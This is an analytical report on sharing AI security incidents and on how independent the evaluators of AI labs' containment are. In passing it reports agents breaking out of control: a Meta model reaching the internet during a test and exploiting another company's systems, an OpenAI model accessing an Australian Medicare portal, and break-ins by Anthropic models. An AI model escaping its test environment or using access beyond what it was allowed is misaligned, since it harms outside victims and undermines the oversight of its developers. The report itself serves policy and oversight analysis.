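When the Trump administration launched its clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, officials were still building a way to tell the people affected about flaws without leaking them to attackers, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that outside experts thought the government had promised too much, though they expected the programme to help organisations decide what to patch first. Senator Mark Warner told the Treasury secretary in June that purely voluntary participation would put the banking system and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary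 cyber callout* (2026). A voluntary scheme will miss flaws that companies would rather keep to themselves, though requiring companies to report could leave engineers sorting through many reports of little value.

It is unclear whether a small containment firm can join Gold Eagle, the White House's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, says that AI and cybersecurity companies will use it alongside banks and utilities, but that the White House declined to name any participants. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*, written after the July announcement, says that the system was not available for public use. CISA has since presented it as an extra channel for reporting flaws, so a startup may find it easier to give information to Gold Eagle than to get any back. ABA Banking Journal's *Trump signs order to strengthen cybersecurity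 from AI-enabled threats* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association wants organisations of all sizes to get useful intelligence from the clearinghouse promptly. The association was thinking of community banks, but a ten-person security firm has the same problem getting access.

The larger limit for containment work is that Gold Eagle handles only software flaws and their fixes. Mondaq's legal alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says it isn't meant for active security incidents, which companies should report through existing channels. The Meta model that got onto the internet during a test exploited a flaw in another company's systems. If that flaw was in widely used software, Gold Eagle could have warned everyone who ran it. But it would have had no obvious reason to tell anyone that an AI model had found the flaw while outside its test environment, or why nobody stopped it.

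### Restricted models for chosen defenders

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 because it thought its Mythos Preview model was too good at hacking for a general release. Large technology and security companies, banks and maintainers of important open-source software use the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. OpenAI's Daybreak programme offers approved defenders models with fewer restrictions on cyber work than the public versions have.

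Both programmes mostly share tools. Using the model gives a partner a kind of threat intelligence, because the partner learns what it can do and attackers will probably have something similar before long. Anthropic said it expected Glasswing's partners to share lessons with one another as far as they could. But neither programme entitles a partner to the lab's records of attempted break-ins or to logs of what the lab's own agents have done.

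The labs decide who gets access, and they have reason to favour organisations whose software many other people depend on. A startup with a handful of customers will struggle to compete with a big cloud provider. The June order adds some pressure in favour of smaller organisations. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including restricted models, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. A small security firm that serves such customers might get access through them.

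### Why agent incidents have no settled channel

This is partly because the problem is new. Most of the serious public cases date from 2026, and nobody has agreed on what counts as an incident. A lab that logs every attempt to open a forbidden file will report far more incidents than a lab that logs only successful escapes. Agent incidents also have no widely used equivalent of the standard identification numbers for software flaws, which let two companies quickly tell whether they have found the same flaw.

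Labs also have less incentive to share than banks do. A bank that reports an attack is normally the victim and hopes other banks will share their own reports in return, whereas a lab that reports its own agent's break-in is admitting that it may have harmed somebody else. Usually no outside software maker needs the information to write a fix, either, because the lab itself has to fix the agent.

The victim often can't raise the alarm because it may not know it has been attacked. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. OpenAI took at least 44 days to discover the access and at least ten more to report it. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay and a duty to notify would shorten the second, though OpenAI may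 have needed some of that time to work out what had happened.

For comparison, a US law from 2022 will require critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The government missed two target dates for the final rules and still had not issued them in September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. The duty to report will fall mainly on the organisation that suffers the incident, so the law would not have helped much with the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which the victims Anthropic reached had not noticed.

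Labs have some duties to report to governments. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The definition mostly covers death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely, so a break-in that hurts nobody may not qualify. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These reports go to officials, though from 2027 California will publish an anonymised annual summary. The summary will help researchers count incidents but is too slow for a firm trying to stop the next one.

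Outside bodies have provided the nearest thing to a channel for sharing agent incidents. METR used private incident reports from labs in its Frontier Risk Report, and Irregular told all the affected labs about the open internet connection in its tests. Both cases show that an organisation trusted by several competitors can pass on warnings they might not send one another. But METR's report was a pilot, and Irregular had a direct interest in fixing a fault in its own tests. A startup outside both arrangements had to wait for publication.

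Public evidence suggests that there is no settled way for information about agent incidents to reach outside firms. The labs may share more in private, especially through the Frontier Model Forum.

### Reasons against wider sharing

A detailed account of how an agent escaped would also help an attacker break in or make another agent escape. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is 10% with ten recipients and 63% with 100. This risk is a good reason to withhold the details of how the escape worked until the lab has fixed the fault, but a weak one for keeping the incident itself secret for months, since a firm can check its own network connections without knowing exactly how somebody else's failed.

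The June order gives lawyers who already worry about lawsuits another reason to be careful. It tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to get into computers illegally, as Levi and colleagues explain. That crime generally requires intent, so a lab whose agent broke into a company by accident has probably not committed it, but few lawyers would want the lab to volunteer a document that prosecutors could use to argue otherwise.

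Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another. If five labs exchanged the launch dates of their next models, a regulator might suspect them of coordinating releases. Warning each other about a group of hackers is much less likely to cause trouble. Sharing reports of agent incidents carries a risk between these two, because a full account may reveal what an unreleased model can do and when the lab started using it. An independent body could reduce this problem by collecting the accounts and passing on only the lessons.

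Misuse reports raise the most serious privacy problem, because they come from customers' conversations. A lab can usually describe the method without identifying the person, but sometimes the method itself reveals who was involved. If only one hospital uses a certain system, a report about an attack on that system reveals which hospital was attacked.

### Labels for sensitive information

Security teams already have a simple way to share with some people and not others. The Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by an international association of incident response teams called FIRST, puts one of five labels on a piece of information:

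- RED: only the individuals who receive it may know.
- AMBER+STRICT: they may share it within their own organisation, with people who need it.
- AMBER: they may also share it with clients who need it to protect themselves.
- GREEN: they may share it within their professional community, but not publicly.
- CLEAR: anyone may have it.

The difference between the two AMBER labels would matter a lot to a company like Apollo. If a lab sent it a warning marked AMBER, Apollo could alert a bank that uses its monitoring software. If the warning were marked AMBER+STRICT, Apollo could use it to improve the software but could not tell the bank why.

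A lab could split one incident into several notices. It might publish a CLEAR notice within days, advising everyone to check that their test machines have no route to the internet. Vetted firms would get an AMBER notice with the agent's permissions and the time the monitor took to raise an alert. A few investigators would get the transcripts and the victim's name under RED. The labels are not legally binding on their own, so a lab would probably also want a contract with a startup it doesn't know. The labels would still make negotiations easier, because the two sides would not have to invent the categories.

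### The US law that protects sharers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, and distinct from the agency CISA) encourages American companies to share threat information with the government and with each other. The Act protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over the sharing and from some competition law, and it bars regulators from using what a company shares to take enforcement action against it. The company must remove personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. Companies don't have to belong to a particular sharing body to be protected, so a lab could send a warning directly to a startup or a nonprofit.

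The Act fits attacks on labs well but misuse less well, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer product's terms of service. A customer who asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon is dangerous but is not attacking a computer. An agent that breaks into another company's systems probably falls within the definition. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about an agent that sabotages a research task using only permissions it already has.

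The Act would also give a lab only limited protection after a break-in by its own agent. It protects the sharing of information, so the victim could still sue over the break-in itself. The government may use information it receives under the Act to investigate or prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud.

Congress has repeatedly renewed the Act for short periods. It lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The current extension runs until 11 December 2026. A senior official said at Gold Eagle's launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act, The Record reports.

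A longer renewal has wide support. The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, which might settle some doubts about agents, depending on its wording. Thirty-five business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate's version stalled in July over unrelated disputes about Iran and military spending. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, also insists that any long-term renewal include a free-speech provision, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports.

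In early December the defence bill had not passed. Congress also has to fund the government by 11 December, and negotiators were considering combining the two bills, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). Another short extension seems most likely, since Congress has chosen one before, but a third lapse is possible. Republicans lose control of the Senate in January, so Paul will lose his chairmanship, which may make a long renewal easier next year.

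If the Act lapses, companies can still protect some sharing by contract. A large lab and a large bank have the lawyers to write such a contract quickly. Companies would find it easier to make a startup wait for its first incident report until Congress acts.

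## Does a company, a nonprofit or a lab's own team get further?

A lab's own safety team has the deepest access and can change the systems itself, but it works for the company it is checking and sees only one lab. Nonprofits and companies need the lab's agreement to get in, and whether an outsider is a nonprofit or a company is a weak guide to how much access it will get. Anthropic gives its deepest outside access to METR, a nonprofit. OpenAI is giving Apollo, a company, four months of access and Transluce, a nonprofit, six weeks. Nonprofits and companies differ more in who pays them and what else they sell to the labs, which affects how much readers can trust their findings.

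### The three compared

| | Lab's own team | Nonprofit | Company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Deepest, though few employees see everything | Varies from a few models to employee-like access | Varies from an API to unreleased models and training data | Good for the published agreements |
| Speed | Can act the same day | Weeks or months to agree terms | The same, though Accenture won an appointment in days | A handful of cases |
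| Pay and hiring | Probably the highest pay | METR has trouble finding researchers | Can offer shares as well as salaries | Weak, with no pay figures for containment staff |
| Funding | The lab's budget | Donations, often with free model time | Investors and customers | Good for METR and Goodfire |
| Freedom to publish | Needs the employer's approval | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Good for a few teams |
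| View across labs | One lab | METR has worked with at least five developers | Irregular has tested models from four labs | Good |
| Power to change practice | Can change the system directly | Can advise, and publish if the terms allow | Can advise, publish or sell a fix | Mostly the labs' own accounts |

Accenture was the quickest to be appointed, but not necessarily the quickest to get access. Anthropic named it six days after Amodei promised embedded evaluators on 12 September, while METR's terms at Anthropic took 33 days and OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors took 65. But Anthropic named Accenture before the two companies had settled what the evaluators could see or how they would report, which were the points METR was negotiating.

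The evidence on pay comes from a neighbouring field. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports that median salaries for American professors of philosophy, political science and economics run from $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Security engineers have better-paid alternatives than philosophers do, so the gap in containment work could be smaller. Hashim thinks access may tempt outside experts even more than money. If so, an outside firm that gets better access to a lab will also find it easier to keep its staff.

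### The case for lab teams

Lab staff can act on a finding as soon as their managers agree. Anthropic's same-day halt to its cyber evaluations in July is an example, and an embedded evaluator could only have recommended it. Lab staff also don't have to wait for records, whereas the Hugging Face investigators got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of their three visits.

The team's power depends on management, though. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" safety team, and Jan Leike, a prominent safety researcher who left the company, criticised it for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* covers both events and a letter that 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed that June. The signers wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from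 raising concerns with anyone outside the companies. Weeks earlier, Vox had reported that departing OpenAI staff would lose their vested shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had removed it from its recent exit papers. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

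Labs have since published fairly frank accounts of their own failures, including the break-ins of 2026. But managers still decide what gets published, and after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, other employees may be wary of bypassing management. A lab can't disband or dismiss an outside organisation, though it can end that organisation's access.

### What nonprofits gain by refusing lab money

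METR accepts no compensation for assessing labs or their models, and Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for their placement. Both still accept free computing or free use of models.

METR is well funded even though it refuses lab money. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments raised over six months, CNBC reports, more than five times its total contributions for 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If a new researcher cost $500,000 a year, $71 million would pay for 50 more for nearly three years. METR therefore seems to have difficulty hiring mainly because suitable people are scarce, although the labs' pay may contribute to that scarcity.

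A nonprofit can also study a model without being hired to do so. In 2025 METR evaluated the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement.

Even a nonprofit that takes no money depends on the lab for access to a closed model. METR and Redwood said they stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and that, apart from redactions, OpenAI's feedback had changed only the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement in drafting and editing the report. The article also quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who says evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood deserve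 credit for disclosing this pressure, but readers can't tell what a bolder draft would have included.

METR's unpaid assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 in September raises a similar question. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. That addresses payments from Anthropic but doesn't rule out donations from its investors. METR could settle the matter by publishing a list of its large donors and their stakes in AI companies.

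### What companies can do more easily

A company can sell shares to pay for work that won't earn anything for years. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Vals AI, a for-profit startup that tests how models perform on tasks from particular industries, announced a $40 million round in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 this year. But METR's donors committed more than Vals AI raised, so a well-known nonprofit does not obviously have a harder time raising money. Being able to sell shares probably matters more to an unknown startup, which can offer investors a return that it can't offer donors.

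Companies are also better placed to maintain a product. A monitor needs engineers to fix bugs, tune it for new models and answer customers at short notice. Customers' fees can pay for that work indefinitely, while a nonprofit's donors may prefer to fund new studies.

A supplier that serves several labs can fix a fault at all of them once it has found it at one, if its contracts let it use what it learned. This is a better argument for sharing a supplier than the savings are. Selling the same defence to several labs should make it cheaper, since five labs could each pay $1 million a year for a monitor that costs $5 million a year to maintain, but a lab that spends billions on computing will hardly notice saving $4 million.

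Labs worry about that kind of sharing. One measure under discussion in October would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, according to The Indian Express. Such a rule probably applies to individuals rather than whole organisations, because METR has since agreed to work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR can staff two separate teams, but a startup with five qualified people may have to choose one lab.

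A company's main weakness is its dependence on customers. Suppose a startup earns $4 million of its $10 million annual revenue from one lab, and publishing an unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing that contract by 20 percentage points. Publishing would then cost the startup an expected $800,000 a year. Its managers would notice this even if nobody at the lab made a threat. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's report whether an auditor who published something unfavourable would see its business "dry up". Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, fears that evaluators who depend on labs for revenue will start "rubber-stamping" the labs' work.

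Freedman proposes that governments license the evaluators. In September, California's governor signed two bills, one setting up a framework for licensed verifiers and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported them. Licensing alone would not change who pays the evaluators.

### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Accenture's appointment is the clearest case of a commercial tie. When Accenture and Anthropic announced their joint business group, Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture also promotes Cyber.AI, a cybersecurity product the two companies launched together. Stanciuc (2026) says in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code when Anthropic chose it as an evaluator.

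Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. When announcing this, Anthropic said the money for independent evaluation should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but that it was paying now because the work was important and urgent.

On the day of the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on the conditions embedded evaluators should meet. The number of signers later passed 200. The letter's minimum conditions on commercial ties are that:

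- no frontier AI company should own or govern the evaluator
- the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies
- the evaluator should accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Under these terms, a lab can still pay its evaluator a fixed fee. Anthropic's direct funding of Accenture is therefore compatible with the letter if the payment doesn't depend on the results, but the joint business group is not.

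The size of the contract is a smaller problem than Accenture's joint business with Anthropic. Accenture's revenue is roughly $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, it could afford to lose the contract far more easily than a startup could. But Accenture has trained thousands of consultants to sell and install Claude. If its evaluators reported that Anthropic could not contain its models, some of Accenture's customers might cancel their Claude projects.

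Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm knows how businesses use AI and will bring that knowledge to the evaluations. That knowledge is more relevant to testing the safeguards on public products than to judging how Anthropic contains its internal agents. The Indian Express quotes Marc Warner, chief executive of Accenture's AI arm Faculty, as saying that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, "so independence and transparency are critical". Neither he nor Anthropic has explained publicly how they will keep the evaluators separate from the consultants who sell Claude.

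Accenture has some reasons to be strict. If a model it had installed for a client did serious harm, it would be embarrassed along with the developer, and perhaps sued. It also has less reason to favour one lab over the other, because it announced a similar business partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). But it still has a reason to reassure its customers about AI in general. ITPro reports that the evaluation deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers, where the same problem could arise.

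Accenture's evaluators may also have less freedom to publish than METR's. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. If that applies to Faculty, which Anthropic pays, Faculty will need Anthropic's approval to publish, but METR, which Anthropic doesn't pay, will not.

### Goodfire's investors and OpenAI's offer

Goodfire has ties to two rival labs. Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025, its first direct investment in another startup, and OpenAI is now letting Goodfire's researchers work on OpenAI's internal models. The venture capital firm B Capital led Goodfire's February funding round, and the other investors included Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, according to SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). The article gives the figure as $150 million, despite its headline. Anthropic's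 stake is tiny compared with that round and is unlikely to give it any control over Goodfire.

OpenAI approached Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand the security breaches its models had caused. IT之家, relaying a report by The Information, says a senior executive proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. Goodfire's managers decided the company could be worth more in the long run as an independent business selling to several AI developers.

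Mowshowitz invites readers to judge Goodfire's motives from that reasoning, which is commercial but also gives Goodfire an incentive to keep the trust of more than one lab. A company that hopes to sell to Anthropic and Google has a strong reason to keep OpenAI's secrets, but a weaker one to publish findings that would embarrass a customer. Goodfire also works with the Mayo Clinic and other scientific partners, so it doesn't depend entirely on the labs for business.

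Goodfire's work at OpenAI would be easier to defend if both companies described it as technical help. Engineers who help a lab debug a training run can do a lot of good without being independent of the lab. The conflict arises when OpenAI counts the same work among its independent assessments.

### Selling the company to get inside

A startup that can't negotiate access could sell itself to a lab. Its researchers would become employees and, once the lab trusted them, could work with the weights, logs and training runs they had been asking for. This is probably the quickest way to get a good method used at one lab.

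If a lab bought an outside firm, the other labs would have to decide whether to keep using it. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, for example, Anthropic would have had little reason to let Goodfire's researchers read its models' internals, because those researchers would have been working for a competitor. The buyer could promise to keep the team separate, but a rival would find that hard to check.

Suppose an independent firm, with its limited access, achieves a quarter of what it could as a lab's internal team. If four labs use its work, the total benefit equals that of joining one lab. The firm does more good by staying independent if more than four labs use its work, and by selling to one lab if fewer than four do. A firm that has been refused by every lab but one therefore has a good safety argument for accepting an offer from that lab, especially if that lab's models most need containing.

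Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. Both startups protected businesses that use AI models, and both buyers are large companies that sell security to such businesses. Because neither buyer is a frontier lab, the sales brought more customers but no frontier weights or internal logs. They also gave OpenAI's rivals less reason to stop using the startups' products than a sale to OpenAI would have. A startup owned by a security company could still reach a lab's internal systems if the lab already trusts the parent company as a supplier, but the parent may care more about its thousands of ordinary customers than about a few labs.

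Labs can also get the expertise by hiring a company's people instead of buying the company. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Hiring one such person costs much less than $5 billion and may deprive a small firm of much of what it knows. Hashim compares the movement of outside experts into labs to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they oversee. People also move the other way. Business Standard notes that Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. Someone with that background knows what to ask a lab for, which helps an outside organisation, even if the background also makes critics suspicious.

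### Does outside work let labs off too lightly?

There is little sign so far that labs put less effort into finding weaknesses in their own monitoring when outsiders also look for them. Anthropic moved engineers into security work in the same year that it expanded its use of outsiders, and OpenAI built its own monitoring system. A more plausible complaint is that when METR studies Anthropic, METR's donors pay the salaries for work that helps one of the richest startups in the world.

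METR could reply that the public is its real client and that payment from Anthropic would make the findings less credible. That answer is good when METR publishes the findings, but weaker when the main result is a private list of faults for the lab to fix. Pooled funding would deal with both problems. Labs could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and a board they did not control would choose and pay the evaluators. A lab could then not punish a critical report by withholding payment, although it could still withhold access.

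Outside work might also give a lab credibility it hasn't earned. Mother Jones argues that OpenAI's four assessments don't deserve to be called independent, because OpenAI dictates different terms to each assessor and has the final say over much of what they may investigate. It adds that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its criticism rests mostly on published terms that anyone can check.

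The assessors have been careful not to claim too much. Transluce writes that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight", and METR gave a similar warning about its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators "do not reduce our accountability". But few people who see a headline about an independent assessment will read the caveats.

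Passing an assessment earns a lab more credibility if badly run labs would rarely pass it. Suppose a reader thinks a lab is equally likely to be containing its models well or badly. A narrow assessment might clear 95% of well-run labs and, because the worst problems lie outside its scope, 80% of badly run ones. After a clean report, the reader should be only 54% confident that the lab is well run. If the assessment cleared only 10% of badly run labs, the reader could be about 90% confident. A lab that gets the first kind of report but advertises it as the second claims credit it has not earned, even if every sentence in the report is true. Transluce's promise to publish which requests OpenAI refused should help readers tell which kind they have.
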